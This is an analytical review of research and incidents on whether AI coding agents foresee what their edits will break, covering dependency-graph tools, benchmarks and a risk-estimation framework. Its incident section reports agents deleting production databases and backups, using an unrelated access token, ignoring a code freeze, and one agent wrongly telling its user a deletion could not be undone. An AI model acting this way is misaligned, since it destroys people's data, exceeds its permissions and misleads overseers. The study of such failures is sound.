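The study didn't involve software, and its models are now old, but it shows that an accurate forecast can be useless to an agent that hasn't learned when to request one or how to use it.

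### Telling an agent to check the graph

Paipuru (2026), in *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding*, ran a closer test with code. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to change a small Python web application of about 3,500 lines. In one version, the agent also had a tool that lists every file directly linked to a given file, and instructions in its prompt to query this tool before editing anything.

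The agent did not follow that instruction in 51 of 88 runs. Coverage in the table is the share of necessary files that the agent read or edited at any point in the run.

| How the necessary files relate to the request | Runs that used the graph | Coverage, no graph offered | Coverage, graph offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share keywords with it | 6 of 27 | 90.0% | 88.9% |
| They are two to four imports away from a file it names | 0 of 30 | 79.7% | 76.4% |
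| They share no keywords with it but are linked in the graph | 31 of 31 | 76.2% | 99.4% |

On the third kind of task, offering agents the graph raised coverage from 76.2% to 99.4%. Some of that gain follows directly from the prompt, which told the agent to read every file the graph returned. Across all the tasks, coverage was 99.5% in runs that used the graph and 80.2% in runs that didn't, but this comparison is less fair because nearly all the runs that used the graph were on the third kind of task.

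The third group also had a rewritten prompt with a checklist at the end. With the earlier wording, the agent used the graph in 30 of 35 runs on those tasks, so the checklist doesn't explain most of the difference between groups. Paipuru suggests that the model uses the graph when a task seems hard, but also writes that the model can't detect a hidden dependency in advance.

In one task, the agent had to add a logger to a class called BaseRepository. database.py creates instances of that class, so the agent needed to check it too. Without the graph, the agent read the folder containing the class but never opened database.py. With the graph, database.py was the first result.

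The extracted graph contains the dependency that Paipuru calls hidden, so it is not a hidden channel in the sense used here. According to the tool's output, database.py imports the file that defines the class. The agent could therefore probably have found this dependent with a text search for that file's name, but it didn't look.

### A map from code to tests

In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tried to reduce regressions by telling agents which tests to run. Their tool reads a Python project and builds a graph whose nodes are files, functions, classes and tests. The graph links files to the functions they contain and the files they import, functions to the functions they call, classes to the classes they inherit from, and tests to the code they exercise.

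The last kind of link is the hardest to extract because projects organise their tests differently. The tool first matches names, so it links test_prices.py to prices.py. If that fails, it tries shorter versions of the test file's name, and it uses the distance between folders to choose among several matches.

Given the changed files, the tool scores each test that might be affected:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

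The weight depends on how the test is connected to the changed code, and the confidence depends on how reliable that type of connection is considered to be. Alonso and colleagues set these numbers by judgement and later refined them.

| Connection to the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test exercises it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| The test depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
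| One to three calls lie in between | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| The test imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

In the shop, a test of invoicing reaches the pricing function through one intermediate call. The test's score is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.56, or 0.658, which puts it in the middle of three priority bands. If a test is connected in several ways, the tool keeps the highest score, and it selects up to 50 tests by default.

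The agent gets a plain text file instead of the graph. Each line of the file pairs a source file with its tests. The agent also gets about 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, search the text file for related tests, run them and repair any failures.

A map of tests can lead an agent to a consumer that the graph misses. The refund job has no link to the pricing function, but one test places an order and then refunds it, and that test is linked to the function because it calls checkout. If the agent runs the test, it will see the refund fail.

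The agent edits first and consults the map afterwards, so a lower regression rate would show better checking, not anticipation.

### Five tasks behind the headline result

Alonso and colleagues tested the map on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model they had compressed to run on consumer hardware. One group of runs had no extra help, a second had instructions to write tests before the fix (test-driven development), and a third had the map and similar instructions.

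| | No help | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Broken test results | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Per-test regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Per-test rate without the five worst tasks | 1.84% | 1.59% | 1.74% |

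The map cut the share of tests that broke by 70%, while test-first instructions without the map raised it. Neither had much effect on the share of patches that broke at least one test, which was about a third in every group.

The two measures disagree because a few patches broke all the tests for their tasks. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with especially severe damage. On one, from the astronomy library astropy, the agent broke all 322 tests without help and 12 with the map. On another, it broke all 80 tests without help and submitted nothing with the map. Those two tasks account for 390 of the 407 broken tests that the map appears to have prevented.

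The difference between the groups almost disappears when all five tasks are left out (last row of the table). The headline figures therefore depend on five tasks out of 100, and on four of those the agent with the map submitted no patch. Still, removing the worst cases after seeing the results isn't a fair way to estimate an effect, and avoiding a total failure has some value. The apparent harm from test-first instructions depends on the same five tasks. Four of them supplied 683 of the 799 broken results, and on two of those four the agent without help had also submitted nothing.

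Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent with the map chose not to submit patches when it saw a high risk of regressions. But the agent with only test-first instructions submitted almost as few patches, and it had no map to show that risk. The extra work may instead have used up the model's 15 minutes or its small context window.

They also suggest that long instructions left less room for the code in that window, and that this would affect larger models less. It isn't clear exactly what the agent with the map received, because the paper describes the short instructions and the text file both as part of this experiment and as improvements that an automated process made afterwards.

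A second experiment used a different small model on 25 tasks. The map raised the number of solved tasks from six to eight and the number of submitted patches from 10 to 17. No patch in either group broke anything, so this experiment can't show whether the map affects regressions.

### Giving stronger models similar information

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with a frontier model, which Alonso and colleagues list as future work. In the nearest equivalent, Li and colleagues gave agents correct answers to questions they would normally have to investigate, and measured how many more tasks each kind of answer helped them solve. The answers covered tests that reproduce the problem, the lines to edit, the chain of calls leading to the fault, the functions that the fix should use, and the existing tests that must keep passing.

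One study ran GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,243 tasks from three benchmarks. Every kind of information given to the agents helped, but the list of existing tests helped least on all three benchmarks and barely changed what the agents did. Tests that reproduce the problem helped most, mainly because they made a vague request precise.

A task counted as solved only if the existing tests still passed, so a large effect on regressions should have shown up in the results. The weak effect fits the earlier finding from WideSWE that few tasks fail only because of a regression. But Li and colleagues didn't report regression rates separately, and they supplied every test that had to keep passing rather than only the few most at risk.

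Hu and colleagues gave agents direct access to a project's dependencies through a tool called CodeGraph. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a simpler agent with three models, on 300 tasks. The tool was supposed to spare agents from rereading code, but it did so inconsistently and raised the cost of a task by up to 28.14%. The agents had to process the tool's long output, and they divided up the work differently when they had it. The study measured cost, so it doesn't show whether the agents broke less code.

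### Writing the callers into the code

Since agents tend to skip optional tools, Lin and colleagues put the information where an agent would see it anyway. Their program, CodeAnchor, analyses a project once and inserts a comment above each function to list what that function calls and what calls it. The prompt didn't mention the comments, which also appear in search results because they are ordinary text.

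The researchers tested Codex with GPT-5.1-codex on finding the functions that a bug fix had to change. They switched off editing and testing for this part. A task counted as successful if the top five suggestions included every function that the developers changed.

| Comments in the code | 274 smaller tasks | Actions per task | 500 harder tasks | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 35.3 | 61.9% | 42.4 |
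| Calls and callers | 85.4% | 33.7 | 63.1% | 40.9 |
| The same, plus data and settings | 85.4% | 38.6 | 62.9% | 41.6 |
| Callers only | 82.4% | 55.0 | 63.3% | 41.7 |

The gains are small, and listing calls and callers added about 10% to the text the model processed. Adding links for data and settings, which might reveal a hidden channel, helped with only a few tasks. Across repeated runs on 50 of the smaller tasks, the comments roughly halved the standard deviation of the success rate, from 4.3 percentage points to 2.2. The lower variation matters to someone who runs an agent only once.

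The version that lists only callers is the closest to a list of dependents. It did slightly worse than having no comments on the smaller projects and slightly better than every other version on the larger ones. In large projects, a few helper functions appear in so many comments that they crowd the search results, and leaving out the outgoing calls reduces this crowding.

In the Django example, a comment listed one function as "used by: response_for_exception". The agent then went straight to the code that handles crashes, which it had missed when it searched for "resolve". On the smaller tasks, about 16% of the agent's moves followed a comment in this way, and 27% of those ended at code that had to change.

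To see whether better searching led to better fixes, the researchers took 80 tasks where the comments had changed the top five suggestions. A separate repair agent fixed 48 of them with the new suggestions and 38 with the old ones, a difference of about two percentage points across all 500 tasks. They didn't measure whether the fixes broke other code.

### Missing information, or failure to seek or use it

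Within a single repository, missing information is rarely the main obstacle, because an agent can search the code for direct callers in seconds. The agent does lack information when the consumer is in a repository it can't open, or when the only link is a table name or a setting that the agent has had no reason to look up.

The best-documented problem with dependents is that agents don't look for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 skipped a dependency tool that its instructions told it to use, and didn't open a file that a simple search would probably have found. When it did use the tool, it read almost everything it needed. This evidence comes from one older model and one small application, but the remedy takes little effort. The software around the model can run the search and put the results in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to decide to look.

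That remedy would probably help less than one might expect from the coverage figures, because agents often misuse what they find. The models in *RepoProbe* misread code more often than they failed to find it. Most of the models that Qian and colleagues tested did no better when they had accurate forecasts. In WideSWE, most agents failed more often after editing every required repository than because they overlooked one.

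These studies don't show which failure causes more regressions, because none of them tracks individual consumers through a run. To find out, researchers would have to record, for each consumer, whether the agent opened it before making its first edit, whether the agent predicted it would break, and whether it did break. Su and colleagues recorded the predictions and the outcomes for small trained models, but nobody appears to have recorded all three for a frontier agent.

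## What incidents in live systems show

No hidden tests check an agent's work on a live system, so people discover damage when a service stops or someone looks for data that is gone. Engineers call the live system production, and many keep a separate copy, called staging, for trying things out.

Five incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 are documented well enough to reconstruct at least partly. In three of them, the person who lost the data described what happened. The other two, both at Amazon, became public through leaks to newspapers, and Amazon disputes what the leaks suggest.

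### A course platform and its state file

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure (Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*). Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, and its destroy command deletes whatever that file lists.

Grigorev's Terraform setup already ran the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online learning community. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate, but he put both in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the platform as if it didn't exist and began building everything again. He saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the run.

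Grigorev then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied over the old Terraform folder, including its state file, so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then proposed the destroy command as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items individually, and he let it go ahead. Because the old state file listed the live platform, the command deleted the platform, along with a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

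Grigorev discovered the deletion when he opened the course platform and found it down. The automatic backups were gone too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He blames himself for relying too much on the agent. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, he told Nolan (2026) that he hoped other people would learn from his mistakes.

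Each of the agent's two steps was reasonable alone. Unpacking the folder was harmless until something used the state file, and the destroy command would have been safe with the earlier state file. To see the danger, the agent had to connect the two steps or have Terraform list what it would delete. Its earlier advice to separate the projects shows some foresight about the general risk, but this is standard advice that a model could give without working out what might go wrong.

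### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane (2026), reports that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into mismatched login credentials. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token (a password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. A single request took nine seconds to delete the production data and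 the backups stored with it.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), Railway's account, agrees with Crane's on the main events but not on the claim that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating tokens made the broadest ones the easiest to get. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to that route.

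When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Taken literally, the agent's reply admits a failure to anticipate an indirect dependency. But the agent wrote it after the deletion, to someone who already knew the outcome, so it isn't a record of what the agent predicted beforehand. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* (2026), also urged caution about details that came from the chatbot. Neither Crane nor Railway says whether the environments shared the volume or the agent picked the wrong one.

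### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform for building apps. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days using it to build the front end of an app for a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code.

The agent kept running commands and deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. Lemkin discovered the loss when he came back to the project. The agent told him he couldn't reverse the deletion, which was also wrong. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the rollback had worked.

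Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones. Until then, an agent developing an app could reach the app's live data directly. The agent in this incident deleted the database directly, so there is no sign in the published accounts that it overlooked a hidden dependency.

### Amazon's two disputed cases

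In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. According to The Decoder, four people told the *Financial Times* that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon attributes the incident to user error in configuring a role's access rights, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It adds that the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, according to a Verge excerpt in Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*.

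Both accounts can be true, because a badly configured role explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it tried to. Neither account includes the original request or indicates whether the agent expected an interruption.

The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A later *Financial Times* article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026), reports a narrower denial, that the second incident had no effect on a "customer facing AWS service". This section leaves out the second incident because too little about it is public.

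In the other case, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from paying, seeing prices or opening their accounts for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). An internal document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that reference was gone by the time of the meeting. The document also described a run of incidents with a "high blast radius", according to Rogelberg (2026, *Proceed with caution*).

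Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the bad advice unless the company counts only the engineer's decision to follow it. It hasn't said what the engineer changed or what broke. If Amazon's account is right, the problem began with an outdated description of the system, which can mislead a person or a model much as a dependency graph with missing links can.

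### Sorting the incidents by cause

Of the causes in the table, only an unforeseen indirect dependency is direct evidence about whether agents anticipate what their edits will break. The causes overlap, so the second column is a judgement about which one mattered most.

| Incident | Main cause | Also involved | Missed indirect dependency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Wrong target | Permission to run destructive commands | Probably, through the state file |
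| PocketOS | Excessive permissions | Wrong target, ignored rules | Possibly, if staging and production shared a volume |
| Replit | Ignored instruction | Excessive permissions | No sign of one |
| Kiro | Excessive permissions | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Amazon's shopping site | Bad advice that a person followed | An outdated wiki | Unknown |

None of these incidents clearly matches the shop's refund job, where an edit does exactly what the user asked but breaks something distant. In the three best-documented cases, the agent deleted the thing people needed.

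At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the backups disappeared along with the data. This is the clearest unforeseen dependency, and the owners missed it too. Grigorev had never fully tested whether he could restore a backup. Crane says that Railway's documentation mentioned the risk, but he calls the warning buried. The PocketOS agent could have known more than its user if it had read the documentation, but nothing suggests that it had.

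The agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS were also trying to repair something when they did the damage, the first by removing duplicates and the second by fixing credentials. An AWS employee likewise told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an agent "resolve an issue" before the outages there. Hochstein, who studies incidents, expects worse cases of this kind in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), where agents respond to an outage, fail to fix it and leave a more confusing problem for the people who take over. He doesn't claim to have seen such a case yet.

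### Two outages not attributed to agents

Ordinary software and the people who run it also cause large failures. In October 2025, DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, went down in one region when automated software erased the network address that other programs used to find it. The disruption then spread through AWS. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, attributes the erasure to a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which processes finish. Hall stresses that the published cause was a defect in the automation and that AI hadn't written the code.

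Microsoft's Exchange Online email service went offline for nearly a day in November 2026, cutting 450 million users off from their inboxes. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that the company traced the outage to two bugs, one that had gone undetected for three months and another that had appeared only the day before. The older bug came from a fix Microsoft had shipped in July to the servers that handle incoming traffic. According to the company's initial report, which Woodruff (2026) summarises in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, the servers locked up under a particular kind of load.

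These two outages resemble the shop's refund job more than the agent incidents do. A fix that runs for three months without trouble has passed every ordinary check, and it fails only when conditions elsewhere in the system change. An engineer or agent writing the fix would have had to anticipate how it would behave under those new conditions. A benchmark that grades a patch straight after the edit would have marked it correct.

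Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. Woodruff goes further and says that people had written, reviewed and tested all the software behind that week's failures in the traditional way. But Microsoft's statement, as he reports it, doesn't establish who or what wrote the July fix. Breck-McKye (2026) points out in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* that companies such as Microsoft generally don't disclose whether AI built the systems that fail. Writing days after the outage, he guessed that a network configuration had failed.

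AI may have contributed less directly. Models now find security flaws so quickly that companies have to install many more fixes, often in a hurry. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, told an interviewer that officials believed this increase in patching had caused the outages. That view covers several unrelated failures, and the published details of the Microsoft bugs don't confirm it.

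### No rate of failure

Five incidents can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counts the changes that agents make safely. In June 2026, the web hosting company Vercel said that it handled about six million deployments a day and that agents triggered more than half of them (paddo, 2026, *The Rollback Is the Product*). Many of these are previews that no customer sees. But if, for illustration, three million a day were real releases and one in a million caused serious damage, this one platform would have three serious failures a day, or over a thousand a year. The public record is compatible with a lower rate, but also with a much higher one if companies keep most failures quiet.

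Disclosure is also selective. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each ran a small operation and chose to publish their accounts, while Amazon responded after leaks. A company that restores its data within an hour has little reason to tell anyone, so public cases probably overrepresent large losses and angry owners.

Sudden deletions are also more likely to enter the public record than indirect breakage. People notice a missing database within hours, when the agent's last command is usually still on the screen. If the shop's refund job began rejecting refunds a month after the switch to cents, investigators would start with the refund job and might never trace the fault to the agent's edit. The near-absence of such cases from the public record is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

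Surveys cover more companies but have similar problems. In July and August 2026, Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

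The figure is a count of organisations, and small risks add up over the many changes a large organisation makes, as they did over repeated rounds of edits in SWE-CI. If a company ships 10,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and the risks are independent, a risk of only about one in 6,000 per change gives an 81% chance of at least one incident. With 1,000 changes, the risk would need to be about one in 600. The reported results also include no matching figure for code written by people, and a large company could hardly have gone six months without an incident linked to such code. "Linked" could cover anything from an agent's faulty edit to an engineer having asked a chatbot a question. Undo also benefits from the impression that AI code needs more debugging, although that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

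In June 2026, New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders, and 78% reported an increase in production incidents traceable to AI-generated code. In the same survey, 94% rated that code as better than human-written code at the time of review. These answers could both be right if reviewers can't see the faults in the edit itself, as with the refund job. Such incidents would also increase if engineers simply used more AI. The software-analytics company Faros AI found, in data on 22,000 developers, that the number of changes merged without review had risen by 31.3%. As paddo notes, neither source matches individual changes to later failures, so neither can show what caused those failures.

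### Vague requests in a controlled test

A controlled experiment avoids these problems because the researchers know about every attempt, including those where nothing went wrong. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 operational tasks based on real incidents, known security flaws or the documented behaviour of tools. The tasks include deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release in staging and silencing an alert.

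They rewrote each of the 69 requests in 32 ways, keeping the environment and the correct action the same. Intent clarity, or how plainly the request states the action, has four levels. Target certainty also has four, ranging from the exact name of one object to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several. Blast radius has two levels, with the action either somewhere contained or on a shared or production system. This gives 2,208 requests in total.

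The agents ran without asking for approval before each command. Afterwards, a program compared the environment with its earlier state. An agent violated a boundary if it changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than the task needed. In the table, the "acted" column is the total of safe runs and runs with a violation, and the next-to-last column shows violations as a share of that total.

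| Agent and model | Acted | Acted safely | Violated a boundary | Violations as a share of runs where it acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex 5.1 mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.1% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
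| Codex, Codex 5.1 mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The boundary violation rate in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only runs where the agent acted. Across all runs, the rate was 27% to 46%. Even that is much higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately made most of the requests vague.

Uncertainty about the target did the most harm. When the request named one exact object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were safe. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% were safe, and 75.1% affected a wrong object. The agents could usually see several candidates and picked a plausible one without asking. They still acted in about 60% of runs at the vaguest level, compared with 71% when the target was clear. Vague intent did less harm, reducing the share of safe actions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

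Blast radius made almost no difference to how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs when the stakes were low and 64.0% when they were high. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents respond to missing information but not to how much damage a command could do. The comparison is a little unfair because it includes clear requests, where going ahead is correct whatever the stakes. The stakes also changed only in the wording, not in the environment, so an agent that inspected the system would have found nothing to confirm the extra danger. Still, one would expect a careful engineer to ask more questions before guessing at a target in production.

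Most of this concerns wrong targets, as in the deleted databases. The results by type of system are more relevant to indirect dependencies. On tasks that change one self-contained thing, such as a build folder or a project's list of libraries, agents went beyond the authorised scope in 14% to 38% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic settings and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute the higher rates to shared controls. A rule for routing traffic or silencing alerts may apply to many services, so an edit intended for one can affect the others.

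That explanation is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways. The researchers had to simulate heavier tools, such as those for managing deployments, while many of the simpler tasks used real ones. None of the models was among the strongest by late 2026, and two of the three were small. The scoring records only what changed, so it can't distinguish an agent that never considered the other services from one that knew the setting was shared and changed it anyway.

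## Estimating the damage before acting

The owners of DataTalks.Club and PocketOS found out what a command would do only after they lost their data. An engineer, or the software around an agent, can estimate the damage before running the command. The estimate requires a list of consumers, the probability that each will break, and how much damage that would cause.

The list should draw on several sources, because each one misses something. In the shop, the call graph contains four consumers, and a search for the orders table adds the refund job and the packing list, which needs only an address.

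An agent can estimate the probability that an edit will break a consumer by using a trained model, looking at past failures or reading the consumer's code. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, the number of lines added or deleted was a noisy predictor of risky changes, and code complexity was a much stronger one.

The expected damage of a change is then:

expected damage = sum over all consumers of (break probability × cost if it breaks)

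In their experiments, Su and colleagues assign a penalty of 0.25 to each broken service and 0.05 to each consumer adapted in advance. The table applies the 0.25 penalty to the switch to cents, using invented probabilities that an engineer might assign before reading any of the consumers' code.

| Consumer | Break probability | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Invoicing | 0.90 | 0.225 |
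| Tax report | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| Email receipt | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Refund job | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| Packing list | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| Total | | 0.710 |

The total leaves out consumers that nobody listed. A company can estimate this gap from its past incidents by counting how many of the broken components were missing from the list at the time. If one in five was missing, the listed consumers account for 80% of the expected damage. The full figure is then 0.71 / 0.8, or about 0.89, and the allowance for hidden channels is 0.18. In the simulated systems, 34.8% of broken consumers were reachable only through a deleted link, so the allowance for a list based on the graph alone would be about half the listed damage.

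### Shared causes

Expected damage doesn't show how likely the worst case is. Suppose four consumers each have a 30% chance of breaking. On average, 1.2 of them break. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four break is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if all four depend on one unknown, such as whether checkout already converts the price, that chance is 30%. The average is still 1.2, but the worst case is about 37 times as likely.

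Software failures often share causes. For example, one wrong assumption about units can break everything that handles prices. An engineer who multiplies the probabilities of individual failures, as if they were independent, will therefore underestimate the chance of a large outage.

A shared cause also makes checking more valuable, because one answer can settle several questions. After each check, Su and colleagues give more weight to the sampled forecasts that agree with the result. If invoicing turns out to be safe, the estimated probability that the tax report breaks also falls.

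### Adapt, check or leave alone

For each consumer, let b be the break probability, D the cost if it breaks, A the cost of adapting it first and C the price of a check. The expected costs are:

leave it alone: b × D

adapt it first: A

check it, then adapt it only if it would break: C + b × A

Adapting is cheaper than leaving the consumer alone when b × D is greater than A. This gives the rule that Su and colleagues derive:

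adapt if b > A / D

check if C + b × A < the smaller of A and b × D

With A = 0.05 and D = 0.25, the threshold for adapting is 0.2. The email receipt is at that threshold, so adapting it and leaving it alone have the same expected loss, 0.05. Checking first has an expected loss of C + 0.2 × 0.05, or C + 0.01, so it is worthwhile when C is below 0.04. Checks are most useful at the threshold, where the engineer is least sure what to do, and less useful for a consumer that will almost certainly break or almost certainly survive.

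If a check costs 0.01, checking is worthwhile when the probability of a break is between 0.05 and 0.8. The shop should then adapt checkout and invoicing without checking them first, check the tax report, the email receipt and the refund job, and leave the packing list alone. This lowers the expected cost of the listed consumers from 0.71 to 0.19. The allowance of 0.18 for unlisted consumers stays the same, because the shop can't check or adapt consumers it doesn't know about.

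The rule assumes that every adaptation succeeds and every check is correct. It also handles consumers one at a time, but converting the price inside checkout would repair the refund job too, so the engineer should update the probabilities after each step. Actual damage also varies. If the damage from a broken checkout were 5 instead of 0.25, the threshold for adapting it would be 0.01.

The rule also never leads an engineer to abandon the change, because it doesn't account for the change's benefit. An engineer should stop if the remaining expected damage is greater than that benefit, or if the system's owner wouldn't accept the worst case.

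### Stopping for a person

In practice, stopping usually means asking someone. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, a developer at Meta whose change scored above the risk limit during a code freeze could revise the change to lower its score, wait for the freeze to end, or give a reason that a manager might accept.

Meta now also uses its risk score to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. To skip human review, an AI-written change must meet fixed rules, have a low enough risk score, and pass a review by a language model. For approved types of automated change, the score must be in the safer half of all changes, and the type must have gone 60 days without causing an incident.

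Changes that RADAR reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. Most of that difference could be because the system was designed to pick safe changes. The result shows that the score and rules can identify a large group of low-risk changes, but not that skipping human review made them safer.

### When checking beats predicting

Su and colleagues tried several plans on 40 tasks in synthetic systems. The scores in the table include penalties for broken services, adaptations and checks. A trial run tests the whole system at once and carries a penalty of 0.05.

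| Plan | Score | Spent on checks per task |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt everything reachable in the graph | 0.685 | 0 |
| Adapt according to the model's break probabilities | 0.757 | 0 |
| The same, with checks at 0.01 where the model is unsure | 0.764 | 0.012 |
| Check every consumer at 0.02 each | 0.780 | 0.092 |
| Check every consumer at 0.01 each | 0.826 | 0.046 |
| Always do a trial run | 0.823 | 0.050 |
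| Do a trial run only when the forecasts justify it | 0.823 | 0.010 |

The model's forecasts led to better plans than reachability did, but checking every consumer was better still. These systems are small, with an average of 4.6 consumers to check per task. The scores imply that forecasting and checking every consumer would score equally if the penalty per check were about 0.025, a tenth of the penalty for one broken service. Su and colleagues built their method for settings where the penalty for checks exceeds that for the breakage forecasts prevent, and they acknowledge that the penalties they tested don't meet that condition.

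Letting the model choose what to check added little, probably because its choices depended on forecasts that could miss dependencies. If the refund job appears in none of the sampled forecasts, its estimated probability of breaking is zero, so the rule never selects it for a check. The forecasts were more useful for deciding when to do a trial run, which can reveal failures missing from the forecasts. Compared with running a trial every time, this plan devoted a fifth as much to trials, but extra damage or adaptations offset that gain, so the scores matched.

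More accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. A forecast that only the shop's direct callers will break has an F1 of 0.67, and so does one that names all four broken components and four healthy ones. Acting on the shorter list costs 0.60, for two adaptations and two failures, while acting on the longer one costs 0.40, for eight adaptations and no failures.

To test this, Su and colleagues took the true blast sets and added errors until the F1 matched their model's. These corrupted sets led to better decisions than the model's forecasts when the task was to choose the safest of several changes, but worse ones when the task was to decide which consumers to adapt. The second result is less certain because none of the corrupted sets matched the model's F1 closely, so the researchers had to interpolate. But both results support judging a forecaster by the decisions it leads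 to.

### What tests, previews and copies reveal

The most common check is to run the tests of a few likely consumers. This only reveals failures in code that those tests run, and many projects test little of the code they depend on. Hejderup and Gousios (2021) studied 521 well-tested Java projects in *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* and found that the tests covered 58% of calls to libraries the projects used directly and 20% of calls to libraries they used through other libraries.

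For the talk *Are Project Tests Enough for Automated Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup put artificial faults into the libraries of 262 projects. On average, a project's tests caught 47% of the faulty updates to direct dependencies and 35% of those to indirect ones. According to the slides on the website of FOSDEM, a software conference, tests caught 37% of the artificial faults overall, while a tool that analyses the effects of changes caught 72%. However, the tool raised six false alarms on 22 real updates.

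A check is worth less if it misses some failures. For a consumer at the threshold of 0.2, a check that catches a share s of failures is worth running only if its cost is below 0.04 × s. At a 47% catch rate, the limit is about 0.019. If the tests pass, the consumer still has about a 12% chance of breaking, down from 20%.

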